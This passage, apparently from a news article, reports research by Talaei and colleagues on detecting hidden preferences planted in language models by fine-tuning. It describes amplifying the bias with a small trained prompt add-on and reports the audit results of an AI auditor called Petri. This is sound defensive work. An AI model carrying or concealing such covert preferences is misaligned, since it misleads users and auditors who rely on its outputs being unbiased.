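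On unrelated subjects, however, the training had slightly shifted the model's probabilities. To make the shift easier to detect, Talaei and colleagues gave the original model a small add-on, equivalent to 16 extra tokens at the start of the prompt. They trained only the add-on, so that the original model would imitate the suspect model's probabilities on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The add-on was too small to copy every difference, and it picked up mainly the most consistent one. The hidden preference then became much more obvious in the text.

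An AI auditor called Petri was told to look for unjustified preferences, but not which ones, and questioned each model in 30 sessions. It identified the preference for owls in 37% of sessions with the suspect model and 70% with the add-on version. For Fanta, the figures were 33% and 100%. Larger add-ons did worse, because they also learned to hide the preference on unrelated subjects. With a Qwen model, the method raised detection only to 40% for owls and 47% for Fanta.

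The method needs the suspect model's token probabilities and the original model it came from. A company that licenses a modified open model may have both, but users of commercial chatbots usually have neither. Talaei and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on political framing, which they expect to be harder to detect than a bias toward one drink because it may consist of many small shifts in different directions.
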